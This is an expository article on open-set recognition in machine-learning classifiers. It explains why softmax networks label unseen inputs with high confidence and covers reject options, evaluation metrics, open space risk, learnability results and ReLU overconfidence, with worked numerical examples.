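# Open space risk in classifiers, and whether prototype and generative models reduce it

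## How a classifier comes to label things it has never seen

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the numerals 0 to 9 for handwritten digits or a thousand kinds of object for photographs. Engineers usually build one by machine learning, adjusting the program's internal numbers until it gives the right labels on a set of training examples. Once in use, the classifier also receives inputs that belong to no class on the list. A standard classifier labels these anyway, often with high probability. Open-set recognition, the branch of machine learning that tries to prevent this, aims to label inputs of known classes, which have labelled training examples, and to reject inputs of unseen classes, which appear only after training. Many of its methods accept only inputs within a limited region around the training data. Prototype models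 and generative models, both described below, are reputed to produce such a region by construction. Checking whether they do requires both geometry and experiments.

### From pixels to a label

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It mislabelled only 1.69 percent of the test digits. They then fed it letters in printed typefaces. The network has no output for letters, so it labelled each one as a digit, and it assigned that digit an average probability of 92 percent. For random noise, the average was 91 percent.

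The route from image to label is short. An MNIST image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so it enters the network as 784 numbers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes them through a fixed curve. The last of these layers yields the feature vector $\varphi$, a list of numbers that summarises the image. For each class $c$ the network holds a weight vector $W_c$, and multiplying the two gives that class's raw score, or logit, $z_c = W_c \cdot \varphi$ (many networks add a constant). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

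$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

where $K$ is the number of known classes, here ten. The label is the class with the largest $p_c$.

Suppose the image is a handwritten letter q, with a round top and a straight tail. The logits might be 6 for the digit 9, 2 for the digit 4, and 0 for the other eight digits. Their exponentials are about 403, 7.4 and eight ones, which sum to about 419, so the network labels the letter a 9 with probability 0.96. It cannot answer "none of these", because the ten probabilities sum to one for any image, so evidence against nine digits counts as evidence for the tenth. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 5 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A weak match to 9 therefore gets the same probability as a strong one if the other matches are weaker by the same margins. The exponential also magnifies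 modest differences, which is how Hendrycks and Gimpel explain why even odd inputs seldom get an even spread of probabilities.

The obvious fix is a threshold. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, give the general rule: the system computes a label and a familiarity score, outputs the label if the score reaches a threshold $\theta$, and otherwise outputs "unknown". The top softmax probability can serve as the score. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, tested this by giving a digit-recognition network 10,032 characters of Devanagari, the script of Hindi. When the threshold let one Devanagari character in ten pass as a digit, the network still accepted and correctly labelled 90 percent of real digits. That figure fell to 8 percent at one in a hundred and to zero at one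 in a thousand, because some Devanagari characters scored as high as the digits.

Another repair adds an eleventh class, "other", and trains it on examples of things that are not digits. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, objects that nobody can estimate the distribution of the unknown from training data, since the unknown is whatever the training data lack. The choice of examples does matter a great deal. When Dhamija and colleagues used photographs of animals and vehicles as their non-digits, the training gave no protection against letters, whereas training on letters did protect against the photographs. Still, the extra class is a better tool than its critics expected. In their 2026 experiments van den Bergh and colleagues found that it outperformed more elaborate ways of using such examples, on small images and on large photographs alike. (They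 ignored the extra output when scoring test images, so its benefit came through what it did to the other outputs.)

### Closed sets, open sets and kinds of model

Closed-set recognition assumes that every test input belongs to a class on the training list. This assumption is built into both the label set and the usual way of testing, which uses held-out examples of the same classes. Open-set recognition drops the assumption. As defined in *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark suite, it requires a system both to classify test inputs from known classes accurately and to detect those from unseen classes. A system that rejected everything would meet the second requirement but never classify a known input. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, credit Scheirer and colleagues with first formalising the task, using open space risk, a quantity that penalises a classifier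 for accepting points far from all training examples.

The digit network above is a discriminative model. It estimates the probability of each class given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, and learns only what it needs to tell the digits apart. That probability does not reflect how common or strange the image itself is. A generative class model describes how the inputs (or their features) are distributed within each class, $p(x \mid y)$. Bayes' rule turns those densities into a label, and an engineer can also use them directly to check whether the image is a plausible example of any class. A prototype model represents each class by one or more points in feature space and assigns an input to the class of the nearest point. An engineer can apply a threshold to the distance to that point, as with the densities.

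According to Geng and colleagues, neither discriminative nor generative models deal with unseen classes without a further constraint. A nearest-prototype rule, for instance, labels every point in space unless it has a distance limit. The discriminative probability does carry some information about novelty. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, real digits usually got an even higher top probability than the printed letters did, so ranking by top probability put a random digit above a random letter 85 percent of the time.

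### Ambiguous inputs and novel ones

Rejection is much older than open-set recognition. C. K. Chow studied it for character recognition in 1957, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how many errors a system avoids for each input it declines to label. Chow's rule rejects an input $x$ when

$$\max_c P(c \mid x) < 1 - t$$

for a chosen threshold $t$. An input exactly at the threshold has a top probability of $1-t$ and therefore a chance $t$ of being wrong, so rejecting a few more inputs at the margin removes errors at the rate $t$ per rejection. If a rejection costs a fraction $\beta$ of what an error costs, the best setting is $t = \beta$. A postal service that pays a clerk one fifth of the cost of a misdirected letter should send for the clerk whenever the top probability is under 0.8. No other rule gives fewer rejections for the same error rate.

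The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known and, as Dalitz points out, that the list of classes is complete. If the list is complete, the only reason to reject an input is that it could plausibly belong to two or more known classes. Dubuisson and Masson (1993) called this an ambiguity reject and distinguished it from a distance reject, which is for inputs so far from the training examples that they probably belong to none of the classes. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call the second kind novelty rejection. They draw ambiguity rejection as a strip along the border between two classes and novelty rejection as everything outside a boundary around both.

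Conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, can distinguish ambiguous examples from novel ones. A system that knows only 4s and 9s tries each label on a new image and computes the share of examples that are at least as strange as the new one. It keeps the label if that share exceeds a chosen level, say 5 percent. For a smudged digit, the shares might be 30 and 22 percent, so the set contains both labels. For a letter, they might be 1 and 2 percent, so the set is empty. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) treat two labels as an ambiguity rejection and an empty set as a novelty rejection. The method guarantees that the set omits the true label only 5 percent of the time, but this assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old. Unseen classes break that assumption, so the guarantee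 doesn't limit how many letters get a digit label. That number depends on how well the measure of strangeness separates letters from digits.

*Learning and the Unknown* (Boult, Cruz and colleagues, 2019) states that "uncertain is not unknown, and unknowns need not appear to be uncertain". A threshold on the top probability rejects the smudged digit, which belongs to a known class, and accepts the letter q, which gets a probability of 0.96 for 9. Hendrycks and Gimpel's figures include a real instance. Their digit network's top probability averaged 86 percent on the digits it got wrong and 92 percent on printed letters. For their network trained on small colour photographs, the average was 80 percent on its own mistakes and 72 percent on pictures of unfamiliar scenes, so a rule that rejects low-confidence inputs would also catch many of the unfamiliar ones. Such a rule still can't guarantee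 catching unseen classes, because nothing in training ensures that they fall near a border between known ones.

### Measuring rejection

Closed-set accuracy, the share of known inputs that get the right label when rejection is switched off, gives no information about unseen classes. Researchers have settled on a few other measures. Suppose a network with a familiarity score receives twenty digits and five letters, and sorting them by score gives this order:

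| Score | Inputs at this score | Digits with the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 12 digits | 12 |
| 0.97 | 1 letter | |
| 0.95 | 4 digits | 3 |
| 0.90 | 1 letter | |
| 0.85 | 2 digits | 2 |
| 0.80 | 1 letter | |
| 0.70 | 1 digit | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2 letters | |
| 0.50 | 1 digit | 1 |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly drawn known input scores above a randomly drawn unseen one. Here, 20 known digits and 5 unseen letters make 100 pairs. The highest-scoring letter has 12 digits above it, the next has 16, the next 18, and the last two 19 each. The digit scores higher in 84 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

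The false-positive rate at 95 percent acceptance of knowns (FPR95) is the share of unknown inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95 percent of known ones. To accept 19 of the 20 digits, the threshold must drop to 0.70, and three of the five letters then pass as digits, a rate of 60 percent. The same scores can therefore look respectable on AUROC and alarming on FPR95. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals* (2026) reports a score that had the highest AUROC in one setting but accepted 90.67 percent of unseen signals at the 95 percent threshold.

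Neither measure depends on whether the digits got the right labels. If the network had called every 3 an 8, the AUROC would still be 0.84. Dhamija and colleagues introduced the open-set classification rate, or OSCR, to take labels into account. At each threshold, it pairs the false-positive rate with the correct classification rate, the share of all known inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly. At a threshold of 0.70, the table gives a correct classification rate of 85 percent (17 of 20) and a false-positive rate of 60 percent, the share of letters accepted. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds produces a curve, and papers usually report the area under it. *OpenAUC* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that a closely related area equals the chance that a random known input both gets the right label and ranks as more familiar than a random unseen one. In the table, 78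 of the 100 digit-letter pairs meet both conditions, so the area is 0.78. It cannot exceed the closed-set accuracy, which is 0.90 in the table, so a classifier can raise its OSCR by labelling known inputs more accurately, without getting better at rejecting unseen ones.

All these figures somewhat overstate how well a deployed system would perform, because an engineer has to set the threshold before seeing the inputs. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a paper on recognising radio transmitters, reports the share of unseen transmitters accepted at two thresholds, one picked from the test scores and one calibrated in advance.

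### Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection

Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper gave the field the name out-of-distribution detection, for the task of flagging inputs that do not come from the training distribution. The task covers both inputs from a new class (semantic shift) and inputs whose appearance has changed (covariate shift). A 7 in white chalk on a rough wall is out of distribution for a network trained on clean scans, but an open-set recogniser should still label it 7. A detector only has to answer yes or no, while an open-set recogniser must also label every input it accepts.

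Benchmarks roughly follow the same division. Open-set tests usually split the classes of one collection, for example training on six of the ten digits and testing on all ten, so that known and unseen images share a style. Out-of-distribution tests take the unfamiliar images from another collection. Printed letters fed to a network for handwritten digits are new in both class and style, so we can't tell from the 85 percent AUROC which of the two the score responded to. Even small differences in style can affect a test. Van den Bergh and colleagues, testing digits against handwritten letters, replaced the original MNIST digits with a version processed like the letters, because the letters had softer, thicker strokes that a network could easily have learned to pick out.

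The same methods tend to do well at both out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested each field's leading methods on the other's benchmarks. Using the largest logit as the score, instead of the largest softmax probability, raised the average AUROC from 93.4 to 94.4 percent on the out-of-distribution tests and from 88.9 to 90.3 percent on the open-set ones. Logits preserve the overall strength of the match, which softmax removes. As a theoretical counterpart, *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) extends Chow's kind of analysis to inputs from outside the training distribution and proves that several ways of stating the goal share one class of optimal strategies.

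## Open space risk: the definition and its limits

Suppose an engineer trains a linear classifier to recognise dogs, with photographs of frogs and birds as the negative examples. The classifier draws a flat boundary through feature space between the two groups and labels everything on one side "dog". That side is unbounded, so it includes points very far from every dog in the training set, and a photograph of a raccoon may well fall there too. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues used this case in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013) to motivate open space risk, their penalty for accepting points far from the training examples. Much of the later work on open-set recognition starts from it.

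### The ratio and the objective

The definition deals with one class at a time. Let $f(x) = 1$ where the classifier accepts a point as a member of the class and $f(x) = 0$ elsewhere. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the accepted part of open space, and let $S_o$ be a large ball that contains both $\mathcal{O}$ and all the positive training examples. The risk is then

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

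Open space risk is the fraction of a classifier's accepted volume that lies in open space. A classifier that accepts 10 square units of a two-dimensional feature space, 6 of them far from any training example, has a risk of 0.6. For several classes, Feng and Pasquali pool the accepted regions of all the known classes and take the same fraction (*Open Set Recognition for Random Forest*, 2024).

Ideally the calculation would use the probability of an unseen input at each point, but that probability is unknown. Scheirer and colleagues instead use the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Far from the training data, they treat all labels, known and unknown, as equally likely. A constant probability density over an infinite space cannot add up to one, so they compare volumes inside a large ball.

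A classifier could keep this risk low by accepting hardly anything. The full objective therefore adds the empirical risk $R_{\mathcal{E}}$, the error on the training data:

$$\arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \left\{ R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) + \lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}(f) \right\}$$

Here $\lambda_r$ sets the weight of the training error, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of functions the learner may choose from. A function that accepts only a tiny ball around each training photograph of a dog has no open space risk and makes no training errors, but it would reject nearly every new photograph of a dog. Neither term penalizes this function, so either $\mathcal{H}$ must exclude it or an extra penalty must discourage it.

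### The half-space

A linear boundary gives the class a half-space. To work out its risk, put the training data in a ball of radius $r$, draw a larger ball of radius $R$ around the same centre, and count the shell between them as open space. If the boundary passes through the centre, the classifier accepts half of each ball. Volume grows as the radius to the power $d$, the number of dimensions, so

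$$R_{\mathcal{O}} = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^d$$

With $R = 2r$, the risk is 0.75 in two dimensions and 0.999 in ten. In any dimension, it tends to 1 as the outer ball grows, because the training data occupy a shrinking fraction of the region the classifier assigns to a known class.

In high dimensions, the risk is also close to 1 even when the shell is very thin. One of the image descriptors that Scheirer and colleagues used has 3,780 numbers. In a space with that many dimensions, an outer ball 1 percent wider than the inner one gives a risk of 1 minus about $5 \times 10^{-17}$.

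### The 1-vs-set machine

Their remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary to a linear support vector machine (SVM). An SVM places a flat boundary where the gap between positive and negative examples is widest, and scores each input by its position relative to that boundary. A plain SVM accepts every input above a minimum score. The 1-vs-set machine also sets a maximum score, using a second plane parallel to the first on the far side of the positive examples, which reduces the accepted region from a half-space to the slab between the two planes.

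Training begins with the near plane at the SVM's boundary and the far plane at the highest-scoring positive example. The algorithm then shifts each plane from one training example's score to the next, as long as this lowers the sum of the empirical risk and a slab penalty:

$$\frac{t}{t_+} + \frac{t_+}{t} + p_A\,\omega_A + p_\Omega\,\omega_\Omega$$

Here $t$ is the thickness of the slab and $t_+$ is the thickness that just holds all the positive examples. The first term penalizes a slab that is too thick, and the second penalizes a slab that is too thin. Together they equal 2 when the slab fits exactly and 2.5 when it is twice or half as thick. The last two terms let the user weight the margin spaces $\omega_A$ and $\omega_\Omega$ around the near and far planes. Unlike the general objective, this penalty discourages shrinking the slab too far, but it measures only thickness, not volume.

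The main experiment took its training images and positive test images from the photograph collection Caltech 256, and its negative test images from a different collection, ImageNet. Each of 88 classes was in turn the class to recognise. The classifier was trained on that class and only a few of the others, then tested on 30 images of the right class and 435 images of the 87 wrong ones. With three negative classes in training, the 1-vs-set machine made 8,129 fewer false acceptances than a linear SVM and 10,377 fewer than an SVM with a curved boundary. The general procedure ran through the classes five times, which would make 191,400 negative test decisions, so the reduction relative to the linear SVM is about 4 percent of them.

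It isn't clear how much of this gain came from adding the far plane. Scheirer and colleagues mention that results were typically better when the near plane moved inward from the SVM's boundary. Raising any SVM's threshold also moves its boundary inward, but the comparison used SVMs at their ordinary thresholds. Moving the far plane did change performance in a separate test.

The same paper introduced a measure of how open a test is:

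$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

Openness depends on the number of classes used in training, the number that appear in testing, and the number the system must identify. In a face-verification test, the system was trained on 12 people and tested on 94, which gives an openness of 52 percent. When only the 12 people from training appeared, the 1-vs-set machine and the plain SVM did about equally well. The 1-vs-set machine was significantly better in every test that included other people.

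Geng and colleagues found that the openness formula can give a negative value. With 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 test classes, it gives minus 5 percent, although five of the test classes are new. They replace the target count with the training count, which gives 11 percent. Both versions only count classes, so a digit test is equally open whether its four unseen classes are digits or kinds of lorry, though the digits are presumably much harder to reject. They also describe a later method whose recommended rejection threshold is half the openness, and object that the openness of a real problem is usually unknown.

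### What to divide by

The slab is still infinite in every direction parallel to its planes. Scheirer and colleagues nevertheless give it an open space risk of zero, because its thickness is fixed and so its share of a ball's volume tends to zero as the ball grows. But their definition divides by the accepted volume, not the volume of the whole ball. For a thin slab near the centre, the ratio they define is about $1 - (r/R)^{d-1}$, which tends to 1 as $R$ grows, as it does for the half-space. With $R = 2r$ in ten dimensions, the ratio is 0.998 for the slab and 0.999 for the half-space.

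In their 2019 survey, Boult and colleagues changed the denominator, dividing the accepted volume in open space by the accepted volume near the training data, which is finite. The risk can then be infinite, and they treat a finite bound on it as the minimum requirement for an open-set method. The table shows the risk under each definition in two or more dimensions as the outer ball grows without limit.

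| Accepted region | Accepted open space as a share of the whole ball | 2013 ratio | 2019 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 1/2 | 1 | infinite |
| Slab | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| Ball of radius $2r$ | 0 | $1 - 2^{-d}$ | $2^d - 1$ |

If unseen inputs were scattered evenly through the ball, the share of the whole ball would be the chance that one of them landed in open space and got a known label. By that measure, the slab improves on the half-space. The 2013 ratio is the chance that a random point in the accepted region lies far from the training data, and by that measure the slab achieves almost nothing. Geng and colleagues agree with the second reading. They say the risk remains because the slab leaves each class an unbounded region.

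Of the three columns, only the 2019 ratio unambiguously separates bounded regions from unbounded ones, but its values are of little use. In 3,780 dimensions, a classifier that accepts a ball 1 percent wider than the one around its training data has a ratio of about $2 \times 10^{16}$. That ratio is finite, and most engineers would call the fit tight. The 2013 ratio doesn't distinguish this classifier from a half-space, since both come out at 1 to sixteen decimal places. The requirement of a finite bound led to compact abating probability models, whose scores fall with distance from the training data.

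### What volume leaves out

Both ratios depend on how the engineer measures the features. Suppose a system recognises one species of fish by length and by brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and counts a point as open space if it lies more than 1 unit from every training example. The training fish are 0.3 metres long. With length in metres, a fish of 1.1 metres and the same brightness is 0.8 units away, so it is not in open space. If the engineer uses centimetres instead, the same fish is 80 units away and falls in open space.

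Scheirer and colleagues cite a paper on Bertrand's paradox, which concerns this weakness in the principle of indifference. In a common illustration, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. The chance that a cube's side is under 1 centimetre is one half if all lengths are equally likely, but one eighth if all volumes are. So "equally likely everywhere" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses the scale.

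Curved transformations are a bigger problem because they can turn an infinite risk into a finite one. Suppose a classifier accepts a half-plane and its training data lie within distance 1 of the centre. If we move each point at distance $\rho$ to distance $\rho/(1+\rho)$, the whole plane fits in a disc of radius 1 and the training data in a disc of radius one half. If the same points still count as open space, the 2019 ratio drops from infinity to 3, even though the classifier gives the same answer for every input. For raw images, the risk is finite without any transformation. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so pixel space has a finite volume, and any classifier that accepts some of the space near its training data already meets the finite-bound requirement there.

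Linear transformations cause fewer problems. Feng and Pasquali learn a weight for each feature and measure distances in the reweighted space. They rely on an earlier result that managing the risk in a linearly transformed space also manages it in the original. A reversible linear map multiplies every volume by the same factor, so a finite region stays finite. But if a feature's learned weight is zero, a ball in the new space corresponds to an infinitely long cylinder in the old one. The mapping from pixels to a neural network's features isn't linear, so a bound in feature space need not hold in pixel space.

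Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, argue that ball-shaped regions suit only a few shallow models, and they define open space by the network's output instead of by distance. Under their definition, an accepted point lies in open space only if its activation falls below that of every training example by more than a set margin. A point with a higher activation counts as safe however far it is from the training data. If the engineer sets the acceptance threshold at that margin, the risk is zero by definition, even though the accepted region may be infinite. Low risk under this definition therefore doesn't mean the same thing as low risk under the original, distance-based one.

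Even with an agreed scale, volume does not show where unseen inputs occur. An engineer wants to know what share of these inputs the classifier will accept, which depends on their distribution. Nearly all of pixel space consists of images that look like noise. A digit classifier could reject all of these images, greatly reducing its accepted volume, and still label every handwritten letter as a digit.

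Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio is "only one theoretical possibility" and that it includes no loss function, class densities or prior probabilities. They write that other definitions might be more precise but would need further assumptions, because the priors and distributions of the unseen classes are unknown. Geng and colleagues call the definition qualitative, which seems right because it identifies a fault in linear classifiers but does not predict how often a given system will fail.

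### When a classifier can learn to reject

Learning theorists have asked whether any method could learn from known examples alone to reject unseen inputs. They mostly use the probably approximately correct (PAC) framework, in which a learner succeeds if, given enough examples, its error is very likely to be within a chosen margin of the lowest achievable error.

The first results on whether out-of-distribution detection can be learned were discouraging. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that no learner succeeds in general if known and unseen inputs may overlap. Even without overlap, the task is unlearnable for sets of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, provided that every point is rejected by at least one classifier in the set and that there is no limit on how many points a classifier may accept.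 The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way, and in ordinary supervised learning a finite value normally guarantees success. For fully connected neural networks, the non-overlapping case is learnable if and only if the input space has a finite number of points. Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are $256^{784}$ possible 28 by 28 images with 256 grey levels.

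An unseen class may lie in any gap between training points, so a learner that accepts inputs there risks accepting that class, while one that rejects them also rejects most new examples of the known classes. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that if a fraction $\alpha$ of test inputs comes from unseen classes, no rule can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ across all cases where the known and unseen classes do not overlap. When one input in five is unseen, this bound is 0.16, compared with an error of 0.20 from accepting every input.

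A bounded accepted region can be justified under a stronger assumption, that every unseen input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from all possible known inputs. Under this assumption, Garov and Chaudhuri accept the union of balls of radius $\tau$ around the training points. These balls never contain an unseen input, and they cover more of the known inputs as the training data grows. The justification relies on the separation between known and unseen inputs, without any appeal to volume.

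The learner always succeeds with enough data, but a single sample size works for every case only if the known inputs lie within a region of known maximum width. Even then, covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of $10\tau$ takes at least 3.9 billion balls, so the method is practical only if the known data fill a small part of their space. Garov and Chaudhuri can also drop the requirement of a gap $\tau$ if known and unseen inputs do not overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly, at no more than a known rate.

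An earlier positive result uses artificial points in place of the missing unseen data. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, proved that with $n$ training examples a learner can come within roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the lowest achievable error, so four times the data halves the gap. Their algorithm scatters points evenly through feature space, estimates which fall where known data are scarce, and trains an extra "unknown" output on those. The theorem requires a bounded feature space, a smooth ratio between the density of the known data and that of the scattered points, and a set of classifiers that includes one that perfectly separates known from unseen inputs. It also allows the necessary sample size to depend on the distribution, which helps explain why it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems.

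In a toy test with two crescent-shaped classes, accuracy approached 100 percent at about 15,000 examples, as the theorem predicts. The unseen test points were scattered evenly, so the result shows that the method works when the principle of indifference holds. On six known and four unseen classes of small colour photographs, the method's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.705, compared with 0.600 for softmax.

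Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, make no assumption about geometry and ask for different data. Their example is a survey of freshwater insects. The biologists have a clean set of known species and an unlabelled sample from the river, and they can put an upper limit on the fraction $\alpha$ of the sample that belongs to new species. An anomaly detector scores every insect. If $F_0$ is the distribution of scores in the clean set and $F_m$ the distribution in the river sample, the distribution for new species follows by subtraction:

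$$F_a(x) = \frac{F_m(x) - (1-\alpha)F_0(x)}{\alpha}$$

The algorithm sets its alarm threshold at the score where $F_a$ reaches, say, 5 percent, so that about 95 percent of insects from new species score above it. The guarantee holds even for a poor detector, although a poor one raises more false alarms.

The required sample size grows as $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the river sample that comes from new species. With the threshold at 5 percent, the formula of Liu and colleagues requires about 7,900 insects in each set to be 95 percent sure of catching at least 90 percent of insects from new species, if half the river sample is new. It requires about 315,000 if a tenth is new and about 35 million if one in a hundred is. The guarantee also requires the new species to keep the same distribution in later samples, so it does not cover a species that was absent from the river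 sample and turns up the following year.

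## Why standard networks grow confident far from their training data

A linear classifier's confidence (its top softmax probability) rises as an input moves deeper into a class's half-space. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs using two features, with logits $z_{\text{cat}} = x_1$ and $z_{\text{dog}} = -x_1$. The boundary is the line $x_1 = 0$, and softmax gives

$$p_{\text{cat}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x_1}}$$

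If the training cats lie between $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = 2$, they get probabilities from 0.88 to 0.98. A point at $x_1 = 5$ gets 0.99995. A point with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1{,}000$ gets 0.88, the same as a training cat at $x_1 = 1$, because $x_2$ affects neither logit. Confidence depends on distance from the boundary, not distance from the data. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore reject the cats nearest the boundary and accept every point with $x_1$ above 1.47, however far it is from the data.

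In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested classifiers trained on the MNIST digits on 10,000 inputs of random Gaussian noise. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50 percent. A linear softmax classifier made errors on 59.8 percent of the inputs, with an average confidence of 70.8 percent on those errors. A deep network made errors on 98.35 percent, with an average confidence of 92.8 percent. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose scores fall with distance from stored centres, made no errors. About two thirds of the values in such noise fall outside the range from 0 to 1 that pixels can take, so these inputs are more extreme than any real image.

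### The ReLU confidence theorem

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large family of deep networks, though not linear overall, behaves like a linear classifier far from the origin. These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They can include fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with max or average pooling.

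For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off. Wherever the on/off pattern stays the same, every layer forms weighted sums and adds constants, so the whole network reduces to an affine function, $f(x) = Vx + a$, where row $v_k$ of the matrix $V$ belongs to class $k$. Because there are finitely many patterns, the network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, each with its own $V$ and $a$.

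Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a ray. The theorem states that if no region's $V$ has two identical rows, then for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ whose softmax probability $p_k$ approaches certainty:

$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \text{ grows}$$

"Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume. In the proof, each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the ray cannot leave it and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. There the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$. Because the constants $a_k$ stay fixed, the logit of the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows linearly with $\alpha$. Ties for the largest value occur only on a set of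 zero volume because the rows differ.

For example, suppose that in this last region three classes have logits $3\alpha$, $2.5\alpha + 4$ and $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 8$ the first two classes tie, each with a probability of about 0.5. The first class's probability rises to 0.9975 at $\alpha = 20$, and at $\alpha = 40$ it is only about one ten-millionth below 1.

The condition on $V$ fails only if two classes' logits differ by a constant throughout a region. Hein and colleagues consider this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, and it would exempt only the inputs in that region. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only increases the distance from the origin at which an input reaches the same confidence. If the network accepts inputs whose top probability exceeds a threshold below 1, it will therefore accept inputs far enough out along almost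 every ray. As a ball around the origin grows, the share of it that the network assigns to some known class tends to 1.

The theorem does not cover units that flatten out for large inputs, such as the sigmoid. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes how the output of networks built from such units stays constant beyond the data, while the output of piecewise affine networks continues along its last slope. A constant output does not grow without limit, but nothing in training ensures that it corresponds to low confidence.

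### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues measured how much images of uniform random noise had to be scaled up before a network became 99.9 percent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on digits, 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

Adjusting the outputs after training cannot prevent this overconfidence, so two methods change the training itself. In confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss penalizes high confidence on them. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) changes each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 to find a nearby image on which the network is highly confident, then penalizes the confidence on that image. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that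 networks trained on CIFAR-10 assign to their top class. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| Other kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| Classrooms | 73.8 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |

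ACET nearly eliminated confidence on noise without raising the error on known classes. It made no difference on CIFAR-100, the closest of these tests to open-set recognition, because its unseen classes come in the same style as the known ones. The theorem still applies to networks trained with ACET. The digit network trained with ACET needed a median scaling factor of $3 \times 10^{15}$ to reach 99.9 percent confidence, but for a network trained on CIFAR-100 the factor was 9.9 with or without ACET.

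### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had made the problem widely known four years earlier with *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates images and keeps the highest-scoring one found so far for each class. One version mutated individual pixels, starting from random noise. Another evolved small networks that compute a pixel's colour from its position, which produces regular patterns.

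Within 50 generations, the pixel version found images for each of the ten digit classes that looked nothing like digits but that a digit network classified with 99.99 percent confidence. The team then tested AlexNet, a network trained on the thousand classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. The patterned images reached a median confidence of 88 percent across the classes. The pixel version's images reached a median of only 22 percent, but exceeded 99 percent for 45 classes.

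Many of the patterns contained a recognisable fragment of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a discriminative model needs only the features that separate one class from the others, so the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the region its examples occupy, which is essentially the argument behind open space risk. They also retrained the networks with the fooling images as an extra class. The ImageNet network's median confidence on newly evolved patterns fell to 11.7 percent, but the digit network was still just as easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining.

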